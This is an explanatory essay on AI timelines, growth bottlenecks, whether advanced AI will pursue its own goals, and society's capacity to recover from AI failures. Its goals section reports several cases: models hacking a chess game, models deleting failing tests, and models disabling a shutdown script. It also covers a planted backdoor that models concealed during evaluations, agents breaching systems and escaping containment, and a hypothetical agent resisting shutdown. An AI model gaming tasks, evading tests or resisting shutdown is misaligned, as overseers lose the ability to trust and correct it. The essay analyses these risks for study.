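Anthropic's staff say informally that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the typical answer in an April 2026 Anthropic survey was a fourfold increase in coding productivity. A METR study published that February had measured a gain of only 4 to 20 percent. That study probably underestimated the gain, since programmers who expected AI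 to help were less willing to take part and risk working without it.

Records of finished work also provide evidence of how much time AI saves. Epoch AI looked at 41 main contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had language models estimate how long each contribution would have taken without AI. The estimated total for a day's work exceeded 24 hours on 8 percent of the days on which someone contributed in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

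Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's assessment strongly supports an earlier date for fully automated AI research. He calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable", and thinks the assessment only moderately supports the idea that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because computing power could still become the limit later.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

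The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, went further on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment appeared. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The group defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work with the world's best researchers and no AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

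Several methods produced similar dates:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that researchers report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
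| Run the group's full model and keep only the results that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the methods draw on much the same evidence about one company. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report influenced them more than anything else. They published quickly and warn that their modeling may contain errors. They now infer a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI by November, but in August even the most aggressive version of their earlier model gave that less than a 4 percent chance, and they could not explain the discrepancy with any confidence.

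Their forecasts were already changing. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an earlier milestone, an AI that replaces a company's programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, though his colleague Eli Lifland still said January 2030 and gave a 10 percent chance of a date after 2070.

The model itself is sensitive to assumptions that nobody can check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one parameter, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move that milestone from 2028 to 2049. The group has since added methods that depend less on this parameter. Still, a forecast that changes so much because of one report can't be more certain than that report. If the true speed-up due to AI is closer to 1.2 than 1.7, much of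 November's revision was a mistake.

### Why the economy might lag

Suppose AI can speed up nine-tenths of a job without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth at all. A project that used to take 100 days will still take at least ten, however much AI improves, so the largest possible speedup is tenfold. If AI makes the nine-tenths only ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, which is slightly more than five times as fast as before.

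The slow part is a bottleneck, which economists call a *weak link*. Computers are the standard historical example. Conversable Economist (2026) quotes Charles Jones as saying that a desktop computer today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The US economy grew at about 2 percent a year throughout that period.

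Jones and Tonetti turn this into a model. They treat the economy as a large set of tasks, all of them essential, and describe how easily more of one can make up for less of another by a number, σ, the *elasticity of substitution*. When σ is below 1, unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output limited by the rest. If AI performed tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP with infinite productivity, and nothing else changed, total output would be multiplied by

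(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Their preferred value for σ is 0.3. The formula shows how much depends on it.

| Tasks automated without limit | Gain in GDP, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 percent of GDP) | Under 1% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (one-third of GDP) | 18% | 50% | 238% |

Automating every job that someone could do remotely with a computer would thus make the economy 18 percent larger. Many AI researchers would regard the same event as the beginning of a new era. The two views differ partly because the formula holds the output of all other tasks constant. It assumes that displaced office workers do not move into nursing or construction, and that the AI discovers nothing that would make nurses or builders more productive. In reality, some workers would move and the AI would make some of these discoveries, so the 18 percent figure illustrates bottlenecks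 but is a poor forecast.

In the paper's fuller model, automation produces new ideas and ideas allow more automation, so growth accelerates. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, US growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060. Income becomes infinite only if machines can do every task. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which is half a percent a year in the model.

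Under the historical pattern, futures with and without an explosion look the same for the next 75 years, so ordinary growth over the next decade or two would not rule out a later explosion.

No official statistics record how many tasks machines take over each year, so Jones and Tonetti used estimates from ChatGPT's research tool, a measurement they call "heroic". From these estimates, they calculate that machines in US private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The general logic of weak links still holds, but the dates deserve little confidence.

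### Bottlenecks inside AI research

METR's findings, if correct, count against the strictest version of the economists' view. Suppose labor and computing power each account for half of AI research and σ is 0.3. Then even infinitely productive researchers would speed research up by only about 35 percent. Davidson therefore argues that a doubling of progress through extra labor already rules out the strong bottlenecks some economists assume. A limit could still take effect later.

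AI research may also be unusually free of bottlenecks, because both the work and the experiments happen on computers and don't have to wait for patients, building inspections or growing seasons. Anthropic's progress therefore doesn't show that medicine or construction will speed up too, nor does slow progress in construction rule out faster AI research.

### Diffusion

Bottlenecks would slow economic growth even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow. *Diffusion*, the spread of a technology into use, adds a second delay. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades, as it did for the electric dynamo. They expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals and airlines, which have good reason to wait until a system has proved reliable.

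They also think headline figures on adoption are misleading. Their 2025 essay cites an August 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Those figures are now old, but the argument still applies, because someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a week and someone who has reorganized a whole department around it both count as users.

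The strongest objection is that AI could itself shorten the delay. Factory owners had to remove shafts and belts to benefit from electric motors, but an AI that works like a remote employee can join a firm without any redesign, and could help plan one if needed. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the firm must still decide what to entrust to the AI and who is responsible when it fails. That seems right for hospitals and banks, but less convincing for new companies built around AI, which have no old habits to change and can take customers from firms that adapt slowly.

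### How far apart the growth forecasts are

Jones and Tonetti review two low forecasts. Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Aghion and Bunel, using the same framework with different data, get 0.7 points. At the high end, the blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) heard Jones present his model and thought even its fastest version was too slow, because the blogger expects automation to come sooner than Jones allows.

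| Forecast | Effect |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.1 points a year added to productivity growth over a decade |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year added over a decade |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern continues | Growth of 2.5 percent a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, whole economy like the computer industry | Growth of 13 percent a year by 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 |

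At 2 percent growth an economy doubles in 35 years. At 30 percent it doubles in less than three.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the gap largely to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint and people in the AI industry mostly do not. The two groups also disagree about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu's figure comes from estimating which present tasks AI can do more cheaply, and someone who expects AI to do every task, including physical ones, would reject that starting point. The Jones and Tonetti model can represent both views by varying one number, the share of tasks that machines can never do. Data on past growth can't reveal that share, which is one reason years of argument haven't changed either side's position.

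### Signs to look for in output

A large effect should appear first in software, because programmers adopted AI early and their tasks suit it well. But code must be tested and reviewed before anyone can use it. If writing code were a third of the work behind a release and the rest took as long as before, even instant coding would increase the number of releases by only 50%.

Teams could loosen that limit by reorganizing their testing and review around AI, though this takes time. Some of the extra code may also be worth little. Epoch AI cautions that longer or more complex contributions to Codex are not necessarily more valuable. People also have limited time to try new software, however cheaply companies produce it, and better AI can't easily remove that limit.

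Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that slow growth would be poor evidence that AI is safe, because weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers sooner. AI has to improve nearly every link in the chain to raise output, but someone with AI that is superhuman only at software would need to break just one link to bring down the financial system.

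## Will advanced AI have goals of its own?

The attack on the financial system that Jones describes requires a person who wants to bring the system down. People who hold the doom-oriented position think AI could do that much harm even if nobody wants it to, which is possible only if AI pursues goals that its owners do not share. People who agree that superintelligence is coming disagree sharply about whether it will have such goals. Andreessen expects immensely capable machines with no goals of their own, while MIRI expects machines that relentlessly pursue the wrong goals. The same question separates Field's two clusters of beliefs, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent.

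### Tools and agents

A *tool*, such as a translation program, performs an operation and leaves people to decide what to do with the result. An *agent* takes a series of actions toward an objective, choosing each one based on the results of earlier ones. A system shows *goal-directed behavior* if it keeps working toward one outcome and finds another way when something blocks its first approach. These definitions are hard to apply to real systems.

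Stockfish, a leading chess program that MIRI uses as an example, never goes easy on an opponent, changes its plans at once when a move upsets them, and sets traps many moves ahead. It is thoroughly goal-directed by the definition above. But it would do nothing to stop its operator from switching it off in the middle of a winning game, because its only possible actions are legal moves and its model of the world contains only a chessboard.

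Suppose an owner puts an AI agent in charge of a company for a year, with a budget, an email account and instructions to raise profits. The owner chose the objective, so in one sense the agent is a tool. But the instructions won't cover every problem that comes up during the year, so the agent has to set itself smaller objectives, such as keeping a supplier or hiring an accountant. If the owner considers replacing it with a system that would earn less, staying in charge becomes another way to raise profits, which gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

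*ASI will likely be misaligned* similarly argues that goal-directedness is worrying mainly in a general system with a wide range of possible actions. It says that an AI with a lifespan of a year and a memory nobody supervised would be "very well described as having goals".

The phrase "goals of its own" can mean final goals that nobody assigned to an AI system, or intermediate goals that the system adopts to carry out its assignment. A system could cause serious trouble even if it had only intermediate goals of its own.

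### The argument in four premises

1. Very capable systems will be goal-directed.
2. Intelligence does not determine which goals a system has. This is the *orthogonality thesis*.
3. Almost any goal makes survival and resources useful. This is *instrumental convergence*.
4. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.

The conclusion is that a superintelligence would probably pursue goals its makers did not intend, and would have reasons to resist correction and take resources that people need.

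The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for the third premise in 2008, and Nick Bostrom presented the second and third together as named theses in 2012. If the fourth were false, the other three would give little cause for concern, because a company could build an agent that tirelessly pursued what people wanted.

### Do capable systems have to pursue goals?

MIRI supports the first premise by arguing that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. A year-long project runs into unforeseen obstacles, so a system that finishes it must keep trying and find ways around them. MIRI notes that people who found ChatGPT not very goal-directed also found it bad at long projects, and thinks the two are connected.

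Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asks what kind of goal-directedness companies will want. In the strict sense, a goal-directed system is a *utility maximizer*, which scores every possible outcome on one consistent scale and always takes the action with the best expected score. Such a system often has a reason to seize anything that gives it more influence over outcomes. But no physical system can do all the necessary calculations, so real systems only approximate a utility maximizer. Grace imagines a spectrum with a thermostat at one end. A system far along the spectrum keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

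A system could be useful without being close to a full maximizer. Grace's example is a machine that tidies a house by following a huge set of fixed rules for how to move in particular situations. It would reliably tidy the house but would never look for a new way to do it. She thinks customers may prefer systems like this, because if full maximizers tend to cause disasters, partial ones will tend to cause smaller problems that customers notice. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

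Others expect systems to drift toward the far end because inconsistent preferences lead to losses. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with. If it noticed this, it would have a reason to repair its preferences. Grace replies that a repair may not help. Suppose the agent also likes oranges exactly as much as bananas. It notices that its choices between oranges and pears are inconsistent, and decides to value those two equally. The original cycle of preferences among apples, bananas and pears remains, so anyone could exploit the agent as easily as before.

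In 2022, Grace described a possible future in which customers mostly wanted systems that transform an input without pursuing a goal. Instead, leading models now work as agents on long software tasks. But an agent can persist at a programming task without looking for ways to extend its control. The first premise, that advanced AI will have goals, is therefore true in a weak sense, but the strict version, which makes almost any goal dangerous, is still unproven.

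### Intelligence and motives

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The usual illustration is the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips. If the thesis is right, we can't count on a machine to adopt good values just because it is intelligent enough to discover them.

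That makes bad goals possible, but not necessarily likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes wording that makes a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible sound like a claim that a highly intelligent system is about equally likely to have any goals. The second claim would be alarming, but developers do not pick goals at random. How likely bad goals are depends on training, which the fourth premise covers.

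In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people crave dominance because natural selection shaped them, and that intelligence, the ability to solve problems, does not come with this craving. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a page about a 2022 debate, quotes him mocking the idea that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination".

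#### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he considers such debates a spectator sport, and he repeated his view that most doom scenarios, including the paperclip maximizer, are "preposterous". He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He rejected the idea that intelligence is a quantity of power that rises from animals to people to superintelligence.

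In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that his argument needs only the commonsense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. He listed occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker doubted that AI would improve much and better models then arrived. He added that abilities tend to improve together, so the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without specific training in each skill.

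Alexander has been more accurate than Pinker about what AI can do. But we can't infer anything about what a model will try to achieve from its skill at sonnets, so his reply doesn't answer Pinker's point about motives. MIRI's claim about long projects would link abilities to goals. If the ability to carry out a year-long plan rises along with other abilities, and if that ability amounts to pursuing a goal, then more intelligent systems will also be more goal-directed, whatever their goals are.

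Pinker's response of 23 November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), begins with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander wrote with the AI Futures Project. In one ending, a superintelligence behaves well until people believe they have solved alignment. It brings cures and prosperity, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Alexander has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical summary of the exchange, Robbins (2026) writes that Pinker dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points". Robbins also notes that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it.

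### Survival and resources as means

The machine in *AI 2027* kills people because they have become "too much of an impediment" to its expansion, not because it hates them or craves status, so Pinker's joke about alpha males misses the argument. Omohundro's own example in 2008 was a chess-playing robot that, unlike Stockfish, knows it can be turned off. He argued that without special precautions it would resist anyone who tried to do so, because it can't win games while it is off. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) cites Omohundro while agreeing with Pinker that AI has no reason to share human motives such as a lust for power. It warns instead that nearly all goals are easier to reach with more resources.

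*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that a superintelligence might act early because it would not control how soon people built a rival.

How much an AI system gains by first gathering resources depends on how long it has to reach its goal. Suppose it gathers resources for *w* weeks, making no progress on the goal, and then works twice as fast. In *T* weeks it achieves 2(*T* − *w*) instead of *T*, so gathering resources helps only if *w* is less than half of *T*. Grace makes the same point about a person in a timed chess game, who should not use up their time getting money to invest in playing better. She adds that people seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI to do so.

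The agent that runs a company for a year would gain from any grab for resources that took less than 26 weeks. If the agent could copy itself onto other computers in an afternoon, it would gain even on a task that lasted two days. Short-term goals are therefore a good safeguard only while power is slow to acquire.

Developers could also give AI goals that keep its behavior within narrow limits. AI Impacts, the research project for which Grace wrote her list, replies that such systems are unlikely to be valuable, so companies are unlikely to build them. That seems too sweeping, since banks pay for fraud filters that can only flag payments. The reply is more convincing for jobs that need broad freedom to act, such as running a company.

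Robbins reports another answer from Pinker, who considers AI's dependence on chips that people make and electricity that people generate a form of insurance. This dependence gives an AI a reason to keep people alive but not to obey them, and it would end if machines took over the factories and power stations. Alexander expects people to hand over that control themselves.

Arepo argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (2026) that the concept is too vague to have predicted anything, and that even on its best interpretation it predicts AI behavior poorly. The first complaint is partly fair, because something can be useful to a system without the system seeking it. Money is useful for almost every human purpose, yet many people turn down better-paid jobs. Instrumental convergence describes what a system would have reason to do, and whether the system acts on those reasons depends on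 how close it is to a utility maximizer. The third premise therefore can't support the conclusion without a fairly strong version of the first.

### Designed or grown?

Critics often say that AI is designed, not evolved, so it will have only the goals its designers give it. *What Does AI Want?*, an essay on the philosopher Maarten Boudry's blog, makes a more careful version of this point. It warns that our understanding of goals comes from being evolved creatures, and that we may project it onto digital systems that do not exist yet. It also argues that judging the risk requires knowledge of psychology and biology as well as machine learning.

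MIRI argues that developers design an AI's training procedure but not its goals. The procedure adjusts a network's internal numbers until its outputs score well. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led our ancestors to nutritious food but now leads us to junk food. The comparison is imperfect because developers, unlike evolution, can look at the result and train again.

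Training could go wrong in at least two ways. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* emphasizes that the same behavior can come from different goals. As long as the checks continue, a model that tells the truth because it values honesty acts just like one that tells the truth because it expects someone to check. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* points to errors by trainers. Misinformed trainers sometimes penalize an accurate answer and reward one that deceives them, which teaches the model to produce whatever they will believe.

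Grace accepts that training will not give an AI exactly the values we intend, but she asks how large the difference will be. People's values also differ, and most of us would not call it a catastrophe if somebody else's values shaped the future. An AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse. Grace compares learning values to learning what faces look like. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but a program trained on many photographs almost never does. Similarly, a philosopher listing human values may forget an important one, while a model that learns from a vast number of examples could come close to the whole set.

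The comparison with face generators works for a model's knowledge of human values, which is already extensive, but is weaker for its goals. A face generator only needs to produce pictures that look like faces, whereas an agent could give the right answers about ethics without being guided by them. Grace recognizes this problem and excludes the case of a model that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals, because its real goals could be almost anything. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether training produces models that pretend in this way.

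### Evidence from tests and incidents

Models do things their developers did not intend, and this behavior is easy to produce in tests. In 2025, Palisade Research asked language models to beat Stockfish, a strong chess program, and some of them hacked the game instead of playing better moves. Stockfish could not have done this, because it can only move pieces. Coding models have also deleted tests that their programs failed instead of fixing the programs, as a commenter on MIRI's essay complained.

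These are shortcuts to a goal that somebody assigned. They support the fourth premise, since the developers wanted honest work and didn't get it, but they are not evidence of a lasting hidden aim. It can be hard to tell a shortcut from a hidden aim, as in another 2025 experiment by Palisade, where some models disabled a script that was about to shut them down while they still had problems to solve. This looks like instrumental convergence, but researchers at Google DeepMind found that the models they tested complied once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority, which suggests confusion about the instructions more than a drive to survive.

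Agents have also caused trouble outside the laboratory. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) discusses an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal and sees it as a mundane danger that AI companies make worse by fixating on a "machine god". In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) mentions a hack by OpenAI agents that broke containment during testing, and considers anxiety about AI rational but much of the recent public discussion absurd. Neither incident shows by itself that an agent had a goal of its own. An agent that breaks into a system to finish its task is dangerous, but better security and narrower permissions would help whatever its motives.

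A model might also behave well only because it recognizes a test. MIRI cites *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper in which Anthropic researchers gave a model secret instructions during training. The model kept them secret during evaluations and tried, incompetently, to work out when lying would improve its chance of being released. The experiment shows that a model can conceal an aim from its evaluators, but not that hidden aims arise on their own, because the researchers had planted the instructions.

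A test for harmful hidden aims is less informative if a model can recognize that it is being tested. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has such an aim. A model without one always passes the test, and a model with one fails half the time if it does not recognize the test. If the model never recognizes the test, a pass lowers the chance of a hidden aim to about 5 percent. If a model with a hidden aim recognizes the test nine times out of ten and behaves well whenever it does, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.5 percent. The test then provides very little evidence, even though the model is more likely to pass it.

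More capable models may hide such aims better, so clumsy deception by weak models is little reassurance about stronger ones. MIRI warns that because the first models to attempt deception are bad at it, some observers conclude too early that the behavior is harmless.

More capable models will not necessarily have harmful goals. In the discussion beneath MIRI's essay, one critic argues that a safety method that works on weak models may also work on strong ones, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Anyone who claims the method will fail has to identify the difference between the models that would make it fail. The obvious candidate is that a strong model may be able to take over, and a model might behave well only until it can. The critic sees no particular reason to expect that taking over the world is as hard as scheming, or that methods that prevent scheming would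 suddenly fail just when a model becomes able to take over.

If models begin to scheme while they are still too weak to succeed, people could study the behavior and test remedies, which is a reason to be somewhat less pessimistic than MIRI. But people would still have to notice the scheming and respond before stronger models arrived, and noticing it will be harder if models get better at recognizing tests.

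## Can society recover from mistakes with advanced AI?

People can learn from a model's failed schemes only if they can still respond afterward. Optimists usually assume that they can, and expect people to notice AI's failures and correct them. Pessimists think the first serious failure may leave no chance to recover. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree on this point.

### What makes a failure recoverable

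A failure is *recoverable* if people are still able to repair most of the damage afterward and prevent a similar failure. The size of a failure doesn't determine whether it is recoverable. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, yet European society survived and the population grew back. If a company accidentally publishes a model's weights (the numbers that define it), there may be no harm that day, but the mistake is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies.

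How quickly harm happens doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. A stock market can recover within a year of a one-day crash, while a language that dies out over a century may never return. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh objects that this leaves out catastrophes that build up slowly. Evidence that AI's effects will be gradual would therefore not be enough to show that people could reverse them.

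### The case for recovery

LeCun expects countermeasures, including good AI systems, to stop bad AI systems. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain in more detail how this could work. They argue that the main defenses belong outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but email filters and browser warnings can stop a fraud whoever wrote the message. They expect such defenses to help against misaligned AI too.

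Narayanan and Kapoor also expect untrustworthy systems to fail early. If a robot sent to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible" stole them instead, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. A deceptive model might pass these early tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor see deception as an engineering problem that defenders can address by examining the model's internals and using other AI systems.

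How much protection those other systems give depends on how different they are, so LeCun's argument depends on their variety as well as their number. Suppose three AI monitors each miss one attack in ten. If their misses are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If the monitors are copies of one model with the same blind spots, nearly one in ten may get through. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn about relying on a single model. They point to the worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many people used it.

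They sort the measures that would build resilience, their broader policy, into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labor markets
- building the capacity to respond, for example through research on risks and more technical expertise in government
- preparing specific defenses, including early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
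- spreading AI and its oversight widely, through open model releases, competition and multiple regulators

They think the first three would help whatever AI becomes, but concede that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control.

Governments have been slow to adopt even the uncontroversial measures. In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan sums up readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track". He and Kapoor are less optimistic in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the institute in May 2026. They call the US government's resilience efforts underwhelming and say many schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended.

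### Why a record of survival is weak evidence

If a technology had ended civilization, nobody would be here to record it, so people looking back will always find that humanity recovered, whether the risk was tiny or large. We can still learn from the historical record how quickly people find the causes of smaller failures. But very few past technologies could have ended civilization, and success with the others is poor evidence about one that might.

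Many years can pass without an irreversible failure even when the risk is substantial. If the chance of one is 0.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − 0.995^*n*.

| Period | Chance of an irreversible failure |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 percent |
| 10 years | 5 percent |
| 25 years | 12 percent |
| 75 years | 31 percent |

An optimist and a pessimist could agree on every number in the table and still view the risk differently. After ten years without a catastrophe, the optimist can truthfully say that the warnings have not come true. But there was a 95 percent chance of that anyway, so those ten years are very weak evidence that the risk is zero. The pessimist, thinking about a child born today, sees nearly a one-in-three chance of catastrophe within that child's lifetime.

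The 31 percent figure assumes a constant yearly risk. If people learned enough from small failures to halve that risk every decade, the total would never exceed about 7 percent. If systems became more dangerous faster than people learned, the total would exceed 31 percent. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* says AI's impacts may be gradual only "at first", in which case early experience would be a poor guide to later risks. MIRI's view doesn't fit the table because MIRI expects most of the danger to come when somebody builds a superintelligence.

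Narayanan and Kapoor would object to using a yearly rate. They compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements showed which. If misalignment is similar, the true risk may be zero, and research could reveal this. That possibility is a good reason to do the research, but it is reassuring only if researchers find the answer before anyone builds the system in question.

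### Slow changes that people may be unable to reverse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control without an AI ever attacking them. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. About 60 percent of US GDP pays for labor. States need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and staffed the security forces, a government could ignore its citizens and lose little. The paper gives the example of states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

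People might notice that they were losing control to AI and still fail to stop it. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that didn't, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. Some remedies, such as state support for displaced workers, could make matters worse, because the workers would depend on a government that no longer needed them. The economy might be booming at the same time, and companies could spend their growing wealth on lobbying, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

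Jedlička thinks forecasts of catastrophe neglect resistance. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs and influence will probably fight back. But strikes and mutinies work because somebody needs the workers and soldiers, so resistance would be most effective early, before most people had much to complain about. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think reversing course would get harder, but they don't establish when, or whether, it would become impossible.

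They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this outcome. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) suggests managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar for other reasons.

In Kasirzadeh's *accumulative hypothesis*, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. For example, a society might start with 100 points of resilience and collapse if it falls below 60. If each shock removes 5 points and people restore 4 before the next one, the 37th shock takes the society down to 59, even though that shock is no bigger than the first. If people restored all 5 points each time, the society would never collapse.

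The disruptions Kasirzadeh describes include manipulation, surveillance and discrimination, so people who hold the present-harms position already want to prevent many of them. Narayanan and Kapoor also take such harms very seriously, but think they are unlikely to be existential. Kasirzadeh does not estimate where the critical thresholds lie, and it is hard to say who is right without some measure of how fast societies recover.

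### Computer worms and social media

Society's recovery from computer worms is a favorable precedent. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their programs automatically and getting better at distributing repairs. These measures solved the problem without restricting access to computers. Attackers could use the same tools to find flaws, but defenders knew their own systems better. Recovery was also easier because the damage was obvious and owners could still take their machines offline and repair them.

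Social media, which Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, is an unfavorable precedent. After a transport accident, investigators can usually trace the failure to a product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. The harms of social media are much harder to attribute, and researchers still dispute them. Regulators have been slow to act, and competition from TikTok has pushed other companies to rely more on recommendations. Some of the damage may be reversible, but people can't organize to reverse it while they disagree about what it is.

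Even easily traced failures can stay hidden if companies do not report them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives two examples of this danger from May and June 2026, one involving the software repository RubyGems and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and reported them to the US government before telling the public. They have not published their methods or named the affected algorithms.

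Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies had said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say these standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to switch their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

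The public announcement went badly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which even security experts struggled to judge the threat and the price of Bitcoin plunged. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that officials named no algorithms and that the experts who knew more were apparently sworn to secrecy. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade that takes down important systems, without the years of planning that went into fixing how computers stored dates before the year 2000.

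Some of the harm may also be permanent. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt when they can. New encryption will protect future messages but not data that has already been copied.

### Would there be time in a worse case?

People could start responding to the weaknesses at once because cryptographers had spent years preparing for a different threat. The replacement standards already existed, and a presidential order in June had sped up the government's move to them. The people who found the weaknesses also wanted to fix them. And unlike an intelligent opponent, a mathematical weakness does not adapt as people work around it.

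Luck also played some part. On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, explains that the attack is not strong enough to justify abandoning the standards. But Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. If the attack had been practical, many organizations would have been moving from one broken system to another.

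The head start may also be too short. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. Matishak and Martin report federal deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for replacing the cryptography in the most important systems. If another laboratory rediscovers the weaknesses within a year, most of the world will still be using the old cryptography.

The scenarios that worry pessimists lack several of these advantages.

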